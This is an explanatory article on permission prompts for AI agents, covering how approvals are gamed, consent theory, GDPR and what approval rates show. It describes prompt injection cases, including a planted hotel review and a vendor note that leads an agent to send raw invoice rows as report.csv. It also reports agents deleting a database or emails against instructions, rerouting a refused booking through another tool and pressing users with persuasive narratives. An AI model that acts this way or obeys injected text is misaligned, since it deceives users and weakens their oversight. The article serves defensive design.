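# Permission prompts for AI agents: how they are gamed and when an approval counts as consent

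## What a permission prompt is and how it gets gamed

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task a person gave it, choosing the steps itself. It can send mail, run commands, change files and spend money. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to reverse, so most agent products pause before taking them and display a permission prompt, which is a question that a person answers by allowing or refusing the action. An approval is the recorded act of allowing it.

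A permission prompt gets gamed when it yields an approval without the agreement that the approval ought to record. This can happen without anyone breaking into a system. An approval is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the log shows only that someone clicked "Allow", not whether that person weighed the request or had stopped reading requests an hour earlier. The problem is pressing in 2026 because agents now work on live accounts and systems. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) lists recent incidents in which one agent deleted a company's production database along with its backups and another deleted a researcher's emails against explicit instructions.

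### One request from start to finish

Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP servers*, a guide to the standard that links many agents to their tools, gives the example of a holiday booking. A person in New York asks an assistant to plan a week in Barcelona for two on a budget of $3,000. The assistant has tools for searching flights, checking the weather, booking hotels, adding calendar entries and sending email.

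Along with the person's request, the model receives a definition of each tool, which gives its name, a description in plain words and the inputs it takes. The flight search, for instance, takes a departure city, a destination and a date. To use a tool, the model writes a short piece of structured text that names the tool and fills in the inputs, because it cannot run the tool itself. This text is a tool call, one concrete action the agent requests, with its details (recipient, file, amount).

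The surrounding software, which is ordinary program code, receives the call and decides what happens next. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual check in three stages. Deny rules come first and block certain actions outright. Allow rules then let low-risk actions through without a prompt. Any action that neither set of rules covers goes to a person. Because deny rules come first, a carelessly written allow rule cannot override a prohibition. In the Barcelona case, a flight search only reads information, so an allow rule would probably let it through. A hotel booking spends money, and unless someone has written a rule for it, the software holds the call and shows a prompt.

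A sample confirmation in Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP clients* shows a total of $3,000 for flights and hotel and offers travel insurance for another $150, which is off by default. Adding the insurance would take the trip over budget, which shows why the details of a prompt matter. In this sample, the travel service is asking the person to confirm the booking. The application that runs the agent may separately ask whether the agent can use the booking tool at all, in a box with buttons that looks much the same to the person.

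If the person allows the call, the software passes it to the travel service, the service makes the booking, and the result returns to the model as text. The model then proposes the next call, perhaps a calendar entry or an email with the trip details, which goes through the same rules. If the person refuses, no booking is made, but the task is still open and the model can propose something else.

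The person judges only an on-screen description of the action, and the software then runs the call. Most of what can go wrong with a permission prompt comes from differences between that description and the call.

### Three forms of permission

A prompt for each action is only one way of giving permission. Its advantage is that the call already exists when the person decides, so they can check details such as the hotel, date and price of a booking.

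A standing rule is a permission set in advance that covers later actions without a new prompt. The familiar version is the "always allow" button, which is often beside the button that allows something once. Some products also keep such rules on a settings page. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes one chatbot that offers three choices for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". "Always allow" and "Blocked" are standing rules, while "Needs approval" implies a prompt.

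The third form is the OAuth grant, in which a person uses a consent screen once to let an application use their account at another service. Under the OAuth standard, the application gets its own key from that service, so the person doesn't have to share a password. Each grant covers one or more scopes, which are named ranges of access such as reading all mail. Our traveller may have connected the assistant to a mailbox and calendar months before thinking of going to Barcelona.

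A standing rule belongs to the application that runs the agent, while an OAuth grant belongs to the mail or calendar provider and keeps working whether or not the application prompts the user. An assistant with a grant to send mail may still ask before every message, but if its maker or user turns those prompts off, the grant alone is enough for the mail to go out. With either a standing rule or a grant, the person is agreeing to calls that nobody has written yet.

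### The Model Context Protocol leaves consent to the application

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), and the current version dates from 28 July 2026. In MCP, the host is the application the person uses, and servers are programs that offer tools. The host contains clients, each of which connects it to one server. In the Barcelona example, the host is the travel-planning application, and it connects to a travel server, a weather server and a server for calendar and email.

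The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires hosts to obtain explicit consent before they invoke any tool, and adds that users should understand what a tool does before they authorise it. It also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The more detailed page on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), is less strict. It says there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a call, and applications "SHOULD" show the user the inputs before the call goes to the server. In technical standards, "SHOULD" is a strong recommendation that allows exceptions. The page does not prescribe any particular form of prompt.

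So the host decides nearly everything. As Li and colleagues point out, a server that receives a booking request cannot see what the person agreed to. The protocol also has no mechanism for tying consent to particular inputs or for withdrawing it later. If one application asks an itemised question before every purchase and another relies on a setting someone turned on months ago, the server will treat their calls to the same hotel-booking tool alike. Support for MCP is therefore no evidence of consent, and anyone judging a permission system has to look for that evidence in the host.

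### Prompt injection

An agent that plans a trip reads a great deal of text by strangers, including hotel listings and reviews. Prompt injection is text placed in material the agent reads, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. ("Prompt" here has its other meaning, the text that goes into a language model, and has nothing to do with permission prompts.)

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a mild example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A recruiter asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate adds hidden text to their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter meant the CV as data to assess, but the model may follow the hidden text as an instruction. Programmers fixed many similar weaknesses in older software by keeping commands and data strictly apart.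 A language model has no such boundary because it receives everything as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that developers can make prompt injection rarer and less harmful but may never eliminate it.

For an agent planning a holiday, a prompt injection could be a line in a hotel review urging AI assistants to recommend that hotel above all others. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the technique to phishing, in which fake emails trick people into giving away passwords, except that the target is the model. OpenAI often designs its agents to ask for confirmation before important steps, such as sending an email or completing a purchase, and advises people to check the details when asked.

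As that advice shows, the line in the review can change what the agent asks permission to do. The person still has to approve the request, but it comes from their own assistant and a stranger has partly shaped it. David C recommends using fixed safeguards outside the model to limit what an agent can do, and in particular to block its access to powerful tools while it is handling text from people who should not have that access themselves.

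### Four ways to get an approval without agreement

The crudest way to game permission prompts is to issue a large number of them. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) give the example of a programmer who asks an agent to reorganise an application's login code. This task can trigger dozens of prompts for file changes, commands and requests to other services, nearly all of them harmless. People pay less attention to prompts as the number grows, which is known as approval fatigue, and they approve the one request that deserved a second look as readily as the rest. The remedy is to ask only about actions with real consequences.

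A person can also read every word of a request and still not see what approving it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points to prompts that ask for permission to run a setup script. The command on the screen is short and routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A request's effect can also depend on earlier steps that the prompt doesn't show. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, but the user has ruled out sending anything except totals.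 Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which nobody can recognise without relating the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself. Showing the recipient in bold type helps a person catch a local violation but not a cumulative one. To catch a cumulative violation, the person needs to see their original restriction next to a record of where the file came from.

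Persuasion can work even when the person sees all the facts, because they may not weigh them. The agent that wants a tool call approved often also writes the explanation beside it. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, warn that an agent may present a confident narrative that encourages automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion in place of one's own judgement. "This is the last room at this price, and I have already checked the alternatives" might be true, but it is also a sales pitch from the agent whose request is under review. One safeguard is to take the facts in the prompt from the software's record of the call and keep the agent's account separate.

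Lastly, a permission may cover much more than the person meant to agree to, or last much longer. Li and colleagues describe an agent that searches a sales folder for prices. Tired of questions, the user picks "Always allow". Later the agent uses the same tool to search the user's whole home directory, and no prompt appears because the rule records only the tool's name, not where it may search. The Barcelona traveller runs the same risk by choosing "always allow" to send colleagues a single out-of-office message, since the assistant can then send any message to anyone. Narrower rules help, with named folders or recipients, a spending limit and an end date.

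These methods reinforce one another, because too many small requests can lead a user to grant one broad permission. Wang and colleagues note that users commonly escape approval fatigue by clicking "always allow", and that such clicks only ever widen what an agent may do.

### Three sources of gaming

Each of the four can come from an outside attacker, the agent, or the people who designed the product. The source matters because a defence against one can be useless against another.

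An attacker is the obvious person to game a permission prompt. Hossain and colleagues assume an attacker who controls something the agent reads, such as a document, an email or a tool's reply, but cannot alter the user's policy or the mechanism that executes calls. This attacker still needs approval and tries to get it by steering the agent. Attackers can also use tool descriptions, which is why the Model Context Protocol specification says developers should distrust them unless they come from a trusted server.

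The problem remains even without an attacker. Many researchers assume an agent that is "benign, but fallible", in Michael and Roesner's phrase. Such an agent can still overreach, or act beyond what the task called for, without exceeding its permissions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore want permission systems to separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended, and to let people reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Suppose the traveller refuses a hotel because it is too expensive, but the software blocks only that one booking call. The agent still needs to find a hotel, so it can propose the same room through a different booking tool, and a tired traveller may well approve it.

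An agent can game a permission prompt without planning to deceive anyone or treating the prompt as an obstacle. It only needs the task of finishing the booking and a route to a finished booking that remains open. "Gaming" here describes what happens to the approval, and the traveller's second yes is worth no more when the agent has no intent to deceive. Filters against malicious text will not solve the problem, since there may be no malicious text to find.

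The product itself is the third source. A designer can make "Allow" large and the refusal button small, place "always allow" where a hurried user is likely to tap, or bury the page for withdrawing permissions. Michael and Roesner criticise commercial agents for appearing to give users control while reducing the control they actually have, and cite an earlier survey of web agents that reported deceptive or missing options for revocation. They examined these products from the outside, so they cannot tell whether the designers wanted more approvals or just fewer interruptions, but the effect on the user is much the same. More subtly, software can treat a run of approvals as a settled preference and stop asking. Salerno and colleagues advise against this because the user may have approved the requests only out of fatigue, and the software would then turn that inattention into a standing rule.

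## When an approval counts as consent

Most work by philosophers and lawyers on what makes consent valid concerns medicine, where a signature on a form stands in for a patient's decision much as a click on "Allow" stands in for a user's. In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), Dougherty defines valid consent as consent that releases someone from a duty. For example, a company that runs an assistant has a duty to keep out of its users' mailboxes. If a user validly consents to the sending of one message, the company is released from that duty for that message, but a logged approval without valid consent leaves the duty in place.

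### Authorising an action and satisfying a rule

Faden and Beauchamp argued in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986) that "informed consent" has two quite different meanings. In one, it is an autonomous authorisation, which a person gives by intentionally authorising someone to do a particular thing, with substantial understanding and without others substantially controlling the decision. A patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders has not given permission, any more than a child who submits to a punishment at school has. Someone who authorises an action uses their own authority to give another person the right to carry it out, and takes on some responsibility for the result.

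In the other sense, which Faden and Beauchamp call effective consent, informed consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. Hospital staff sometimes use "consenting the patient" to mean getting a signature. A North Carolina statute made a signed form valid as long as a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the actual patient had not.

A person can also authorise something fully without giving consent that the rules recognise. Faden and Beauchamp imagine 19-year-old twins, Carol and Martie, in a car accident. Martie has only one kidney and urgently needs a transplant. Carol has thought about this situation for years, talks it over with the surgeons and agrees to donate, but their parents sue. Carol has fully authorised the operation, yet her consent is ineffective because the age of consent for surgery in their state is 21.

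A permission log records effective consent, and usually the only rule that consent has to satisfy is that someone logged in to the account pressed the button. Faden and Beauchamp accept the use of rules, since no institution can look inside people's heads, but they think rules should be judged by how well they secure real authorisation. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more real authorisations, lets through fewer approvals that authorise nothing, and turns away fewer people who have truly decided. By these criteria, a single "allow everything" button does badly because it lets through too many approvals that authorise nothing, and a password check before every calendar entry probably does badly because it turns away too many people who have truly decided.

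The standard is also less demanding than it sounds. Faden and Beauchamp require substantial rather than complete understanding, and they accept that a patient could knowingly authorise a doctor to make every treatment decision. By the same reasoning, a person can genuinely authorise an agent to do a broad job. Their analysis covers only medicine and research, although they conceded that one could extend the idea to withdrawing money from an account or hiring a human agent.

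### Judging the request instead of the understanding

Requiring substantial understanding is a problem because people often lack it. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent* (2021), cite a survey of American cancer patients who had joined clinical trials. 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment under study had already proved to be the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Almost two thirds failed to recognise that taking part carried extra risks. On a strict reading of Faden and Beauchamp, much medical research has gone ahead without valid consent, yet hardly anyone has called for it to stop.

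Miller and Wertheimer's *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) revises the theory of consent by treating it as a transaction between two parties who both have interests at stake. On this view, researchers need fair notice of when they may rely on a "yes", and they need only make reasonable efforts to ensure that someone has understood. If they have behaved fairly, the consent can be binding even though the understanding was imperfect. PRIMR's *From the Director Informed Consent Fair Transaction and Fond Remembrance*, a tribute to Wertheimer from the head of a research ethics organisation, calls the paper brilliant but doubts that comprehension should be dropped as a requirement.

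Fairness requires someone who asks for consent to put the other person in a good enough position to decide. The asker cannot rely on a "yes" that results from their failure to do so. Dougherty illustrates this with officials who dig up hazardous waste in order to move it, and a pedestrian who gets hurt taking a short cut across the site. Whether the pedestrian must bear the responsibility depends on what was in their mind and also on whether the officials had good reason to dig, kept the danger down and publicised it. Once the asker has done their part, people who don't bother to read are responsible for their own ignorance. Dougherty gives the example of people who tick the box beside terms and conditions without reading them, provided the terms are of reasonable length.

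Millum and Bromwich are among the writers who require the least understanding for consent, but even they hold that people must know that someone is asking for their consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they would be consenting to. If a doctor asks to draw blood and the patient mishears it as a question about the traffic, the patient's "yes" does not count as consent to the blood draw.

Dougherty sets a higher minimum of understanding for serious decisions. In one example, a medic finds a refugee trapped in a collapsed shelter. Moving the refugee carries a 50% risk of paralysis, and there are other options. The two share no language, so the medic can only mime the rescue, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. Dougherty thinks the medic has done everything possible but still lacks valid consent, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk or the alternatives. The medic must instead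 act in the refugee's best interests. So fairness can make up for some missing understanding, but not for ignorance of the main things at stake.

### A tired user and a misleading prompt

Suppose the traveller planning a week in Barcelona has been answering prompts all evening. The next prompt is a short, accurate request for permission to pay a named hotel $1,400 for seven nights, with no refunds. The traveller presses "Allow" within a second.

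If the traveller took in almost nothing, the approval isn't an autonomous authorisation. On the fair-transaction view it probably still binds, because the request was clear and easy to refuse, and the hotel had good reason to rely on the answer. That seems the better verdict, since otherwise nobody could depend on an approval. But whether a request is fair also depends on what came before it. Dougherty describes a doctor who gives an anxious patient a sedative, knowing that it clouds people's thinking and makes them worry less about risks, and then gets the patient to agree to an operation. The consent is invalid because the doctor caused the state of mind that led to it. Software that asks forty pointless questions before a serious one does something similar, though milder, because the traveller could have stopped for the night.

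How much the asker has to do also depends on any signs they can see that the person hasn't understood. For Dougherty, an information sheet may be enough for a typical volunteer in a low-risk study, but if a particular volunteer says they haven't understood it, the researcher may have to talk it through. Very fast answers to a software prompt may be a similar sign. On Millum and Bromwich's account, the traveller did not consent if they thought the box was a notification to dismiss, though the account would allow that a hotel acting in good faith may have done nothing wrong.

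Suppose a rested traveller reads every word of a prompt that says "Share itinerary with hotel" and approves it, but the call also sends scans of two passports. The approval isn't consent under either theory. Under one, the traveller didn't authorise the action because they didn't understand it, and under the other, the request was unfair because it left out something important.

Bromwich and Millum (2013) use the term "fraudulent disclosure" for cases in which the asker withholds or misstates something they know and have reason to think would affect the decision. A disclosure can be fraudulent in this sense without a bad motive. At the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital, researchers injected patients with cancer cells without telling them what the cells were, because they believed withholding this was better for the patients. Their worry about how patients would react to the word "cancer" was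 a sign that the word mattered. A designer who writes "sync" in a permission prompt because "upload" puts people off is making the same mistake on a smaller scale.

Consent can still be valid when the person asking for it honestly doesn't know all the risks. Millum and Bromwich compare two researchers testing a drug. One discloses the two risks she knows of and adds that there may be others. The second says the same but conceals a third risk she knows of. Both volunteers understand the same facts, yet only the first has given valid consent. For permission prompts, this means that a company whose software holds the full details of a call can't rely on a vague summary. When the effects of an action really are unknown, for instance when the software runs a downloaded script, a fair prompt has to disclose that. Choosing not to find out doesn't excuse the company, since Bromwich and Millum treat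 wilful ignorance as another way of controlling the decision.

### When someone else does the deceiving

In a prompt injection, the deceiver is a stranger who planted text in a review or an invoice, and the company whose software asks for approval may not know about it. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is valid in cases like this.

Dougherty, in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), argued that deceiving someone about a deal-breaker, a fact that would have made them refuse, voids their consent, because we consent only to what we mean to allow. Dougherty accepts the awkward consequence that consent can be invalid even when nobody lied. For example, Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Courtney's consent is therefore invalid, but in Dougherty's view Candace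 has done nothing wrong, because her ignorance fully excuses her.

Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, think Courtney's consent is valid. They argue that a lie voids consent because the liar uses superior knowledge to control someone else's choice, and Candace knew no more than Courtney did. They also object that Dougherty's account would oblige people to look for anything that might put the other person off, and would turn ordinary regret into a rights violation.

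The underlying question in this dispute is whether the source of a false belief affects consent. Dougherty, in *Deception and Consent*, distinguishes accounts based on the asker's duties, where the source matters a great deal, from accounts based on what the consenting person needs to be aware of, where an innocent mistake can undermine consent as much as a lie. Work on threats by third parties shows a similar split. Kiener, in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, argues that validity depends on how the recipient of the consent behaves, while Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, argues that a blameless recipient is not enough to establish whether the consent is valid. *Consent under coercion* (2023) seeks a middle position in which such consent is only partly valid. Because threats differ from tricks, these arguments apply only loosely to agents compromised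 by prompt injection.

An injected agent's request also involves more parties than the skis example. Suppose a planted review leads the agent to propose a mediocre hotel, and the prompt accurately shows the hotel, dates and price. If the hotel had no part in planting the review, it is in Candace's position, and on Bromwich and Millum's view the booking is valid. On Dougherty's earlier view, the booking is invalid if the traveller would have refused on learning why the agent picked that hotel.

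The theories come closer to agreeing when the injection changes what the person thinks they are allowing. In the invoice example from the previous section, a user who had ruled out sending anything except totals approved sending a file of raw invoice rows with a harmless name. Even under the weakest requirement of understanding, agreeing to send totals isn't consent to sending the rows. The maker of the software also isn't quite as innocent as Candace. It may not have known about the attack, but it had records of where the file came from and what the user had asked for, and it didn't display these facts to the user, who needed them.

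Designers of permission systems should judge whether an approval is valid separately from who is to blame or who pays for the damage. An approval that a stranger obtained by deceiving the user should not count as consent, so the software should stop relying on it and undo what it can. If the user later says "never mind, it's fine", that doesn't make the original approval valid. Bromwich and Millum point out that a decision does not become less controlled because the person has since changed their attitude to it.

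In a series of studies in the Yale Law Journal, Sommers found that ordinary people often regard agreement obtained by deception as consent, including in surgery, police searches and contracts. Users who are tricked into approving a prompt may therefore not complain, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the prompt is fair.

### The standard in EU data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes several of these ideas legal conditions. Article 4(11) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) explains that an organisation needs consent for each purpose it wants to use data for.

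Article 7 of the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to prove that the person consented. If the request for consent is part of a longer document, it must stand apart from the rest and use plain language. People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was, although it doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. Anyone judging whether consent was free must also pay close attention to whether the company made a service conditional on consent to data use that the service didn't need.

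The best-known ruling on what counts as an affirmative action is Planet49, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2019. Planet49, a German company, ran an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box accepting cookies that tracked the entrant's browsing for advertising. A German consumer federation sued. The court held that a pre-ticked box does not produce valid consent, because nobody can tell whether a person who left it ticked agreed or never noticed it. It also held that pressing the button to enter the lottery was not consent to the cookies. The court applied these rules to cookies whether or not they contained personal data, under a separate EU directive on electronic communications.

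An agent's permission prompt could have the same defect as Planet49's checkbox if "always allow" is already ticked when the prompt opens, or if a "Book" button also lets the travel service share the traveller's details for marketing. The rule that consent must be as easy to withdraw as to give is a problem for any product in which one tap creates a standing permission but removing it means searching through four menus.

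Withdrawing consent is hard even with a well-designed button for it. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another. The first restaurant still has the address. If the user changes their mind halfway through a task that involves several agents, one of them may keep working. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a more persistent version of the problem in AI training, where a model can still reflect a person's data long after they withdraw consent.

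The GDPR covers only personal data, and consent is just one of the legal grounds an organisation can have for using it. An agent that deletes source code or restarts a server may not be processing personal data at all, so compliance with the GDPR doesn't show that its user consented to either action. Consent under the GDPR also has to come from the person the data describes. If an agent emails a restaurant a list of dinner guests and their allergies, the host's approval doesn't count as the guests' consent.

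### Six questions for any approval

The theories differ on hard cases, but together with the law they suggest six questions to ask about an approval and the particular tool call that relies on it.

1. *Truth: did the prompt show the effect truthfully?* A false or selective description gives the asker control over the decision. The thing to compare it with is the call that the software will actually run. Good intentions make no difference, and where the effect is unknown the prompt should say that.

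2. *Understanding: could this person have understood it?* The word is "could" because people may decide not to read a fair request. Jargon fails, as does a prompt in a language the person doesn't speak. At a minimum, they must have realised that they were giving permission, and for what kind of action.

3. *Refusal: could they refuse without penalty?* Going without the thing refused is not a penalty. A traveller who turns down a hotel simply has no hotel yet. It is a penalty if the agent then throws away the rest of the itinerary, or repeats the request until the traveller gives in.

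4. *Coverage: does the approval cover this action?* In an example from Millum and Bromwich, Yusef says yes when Shannon asks to kiss him. That lets one person do one thing, and she still may not cut his hair. Broad permissions have unspoken limits too. Dougherty imagines someone who agrees to an unspecified surprise and could reasonably complain if it turned out to be a punch.

5. *Duration: is it still in force?* Yusef agreed to a kiss now, not tomorrow. An approval can lapse because its time is up, because the person withdrew it, or because circumstances have changed so much that it no longer fits. Jenkins and colleagues note that the same authorisation may carry a different weight from one day to the next.

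6. *Authority: had this person the authority to give it?* Carol's case shows that someone can decide with great care and still not be entitled to decide. With agents the usual problem is that the person at the keyboard is approving the use of an employer's money or another person's data.

A clear "no" to any one of these questions means the approval isn't consent to that call. The table applies these questions to three examples. The first two are the tired traveller's $1,400 hotel and the injected request to send the auditor a file called report.csv. In the third, an employee chose "always allow" for email so that the agent could send an out-of-office message, and six months later the agent used that rule to offer a client a discount.

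| Question | Hotel payment | Invoice file | Discount by email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Yes: hotel, dates, price and refund terms were on screen | No: the file name concealed the raw rows | Partly: the button named the email tool but not how far the rule reached |
| Understanding | Yes, though the traveller may not have read it | No: nothing on screen revealed the contents | Doubtful: few people would picture a discount offer |
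| Refusal | Yes: the rest of the plan would have stayed in place | Yes | Yes: "allow once" was also available |
| Coverage | Yes: this booking only | No: the user had allowed totals only | No: the employee had an out-of-office message in mind |
| Duration | Yes: the payment followed at once | Yes | Doubtful: nobody had looked at the rule for six months |
| Authority | Yes: it was the traveller's own card | Depends on the user's role | No: only a manager may offer discounts |
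| Is it consent? | Yes, unless the software wore the traveller down or they did not realise it was a payment | No | No |

The hotel payment is the only borderline case. It passes because the second question is about what the traveller could have understood, but someone who follows Faden and Beauchamp strictly would reject it. The invoice request fails even though the user was alert, had a real choice and answered a moment before the call ran.

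The employee had no authority to approve the discount, so a better prompt could not have entirely fixed the problem. Clearer wording might have shown what the rule covered, and an expiry date would have ended it in time, but the request for the discount has to go to someone who can authorise it.

### Does almost any online consent pass?

Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, argues in *Murky Consent* (2024) that consent in privacy law is mostly a fiction. Under the usual American approach, a company posts a notice and treats people who keep using the service as having agreed, though continued use is hardly evidence of agreement. The European approach requires an explicit "yes", but people get such requests from far too many organisations, and even experts can't predict what an algorithm will do with the data. Solove doesn't think better forms will solve this. He argues that the law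 should instead treat most privacy consent as somewhere between real consent and none, and let it give companies only weak, limited permission to use data. Companies would still have other duties, including to be loyal to the people concerned and not to expose them to unreasonable risk.

Someone who gives an agent access to their mailbox for a year is no better at predicting what will happen than someone who accepts a privacy policy. This objection to treating approval as consent is weaker for a prompt about one specific action, such as "Pay this hotel $1,400?", because people can answer that question.

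The requirements for valid consent should rise with the stakes. Dougherty says that people lack protection if the standard is too low and miss out on dealings that would have been good for them if it is too high. Consenting to a tattoo, for example, takes a clearer head than consenting to a roller coaster ride. Medicine already works this way to some extent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as a requirement at least for substantial interventions, and Faden and Beauchamp accept that many routine, low-risk decisions can stay with the doctor.

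A quick tap is enough to approve an agent's calendar entry, which the user can delete. A large payment calls for a prompt that clearly shows the amount, the recipient and the refund terms, and perhaps a short delay. For the most sensitive decisions, Jenkins and colleagues suggest treating consent as a security check, so that the person has to prove who they are instead of pressing "yes". Someone other than the agent requesting approval should decide how much approval each action needs.

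An approval that barely passes the test gives weak permission, enough for small and reversible actions but nothing larger, which concedes part of Solove's case. When little is at stake, it makes sense to accept less understanding or a longer-lasting permission. The prompt can be brief, and the user can answer it with little attention, but it still has to be true. The philosopher Neil Manson has argued that deception voids consent only when it hides a strong deal-breaker. Bromwich and Millum reply that a lie which changes someone's decision controls it completely, even if that person could easily have felt otherwise. An accurate description also takes no extra effort from the user.

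## How to tell whether people still read the prompts

A clear prompt gives people the chance to understand what they are approving, but a company has to measure whether they read it. Most companies already know their approval rate, the share of permission prompts that people answer with "Allow". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its prompts.

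### Why an approval rate proves little

Careful readers would produce a high approval rate too, so a rate that high doesn't prove that nobody is reading. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 2 of them are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 2 and approves the other 998, which is an approval rate of 99.8%. Someone who clicks "Allow" without looking has a rate of 100%, only 0.2 percentage points higher.

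If 2 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, people who approve 97% are refusing more than they need to. They turn down 30 in 1,000, and at least 28 of those are harmless, perhaps refused because people changed their minds or wanted the job done differently. The approval rate doesn't show whether the 30 refusals include the 2 dangerous requests.

Two other figures do separate good reviewers from bad ones. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or unauthorised requests that reviewers approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless, authorised requests that they approve. The table gives all three rates for the 1,000 requests.

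| Reviewer | Approval rate | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 99.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refuses 3% at random | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. This shows that the same people are willing to say no to the agent. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and users may reject a plan just to ask for changes, so even a careful user would probably reject more plans than commands.

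The approval rate also leaves out everyone who has stopped seeing prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%. The rise to 97% might mean that users became less attentive, that the agent made fewer bad requests, or that a different mix of users was still seeing prompts.

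Calculating an unsafe approval rate requires knowing which requests were dangerous, and ordinary logs don't record that. Researchers studying older kinds of warnings have worked around this by watching people closely or by creating the risky requests themselves.

### Evidence from phones and browsers

In 2011, the last screen before installing an Android app listed the permissions it requested, and the user could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online, then watched 25 others install apps on their own phones in a coffee shop. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the coffee shop, 4 of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess looked at them. Another 10 knew the list existed but did not look at it, and the remaining 10 did not know the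 screen listed permissions. Three people said they used to read the list but had given up.

Few people understood the permissions, either. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. In the coffee shop, the researchers asked whether a familiar app could send text messages without its owner knowing. Nine of the 25 people answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Part of the confusion came from the layout, which put large category headings above small, precise labels. For a permission under the heading "Services that cost you money", almost as many people wrongly thought it let an app charge their credit card as knew it let the app make phone calls.

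The study also shows why asking people whether they read prompts isn't much use. In the survey, 57% claimed to have cancelled an installation because of the app's permissions. When the researchers asked the same question in person, only 5 of 25 people could give details. Two of those five could explain few or none of the permissions on an app they used.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that users heed many browser warnings, although results like those above had persuaded many security experts that users ignore them all. The study covered 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed during ordinary browsing, using data from people who had agreed to share it. Users clicked past only 7% of Firefox's malware warnings and 23% of Chrome's. For SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't verify a site's identity, the figures were 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

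People can take warnings seriously, and the design seems to matter a great deal, but it doesn't explain the whole gap between the browsers. Chrome didn't let anyone past SSL warnings on certain important sites, so its figures left out some of the cases where users would have been most careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also remembered exceptions, so a person who visited the same misconfigured site nine times might be counted once in Firefox's data and nine times in Chrome's.

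Comparisons within each browser are better evidence about design. Chrome described the specific fault in the main text of its SSL warning, and the share of people who clicked through ranged from 57% for an expired certificate to 82% for one from an untrusted issuer. Firefox described the fault in a second box that appeared after people had chosen to go on, and the type of fault made little difference to how many clicked through. People clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of SSL warnings. Extra clicks did little to deter people. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs more often.

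Technical skill didn't seem to make people more careful. Linux users, who are probably more technical than average, clicked past 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users. Programmers may therefore be no more careful than other people with an agent's prompts.

People may also respond to a dialog out of habits they formed elsewhere. Böhme and Köpsell's *Trained to accept?* (2010) describes a field experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool each saw one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more often people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that made clear the choice was voluntary led to fewer acceptances, contrary to predictions from social psychology. Böhme and Köpsell think people were so used to accepting licence agreements in order to use software that they agreed to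 anything similar by reflex. If so, the version with the most acceptances was the one people thought about least, and a company that compared only acceptance rates would have chosen it.

### How quickly attention fades

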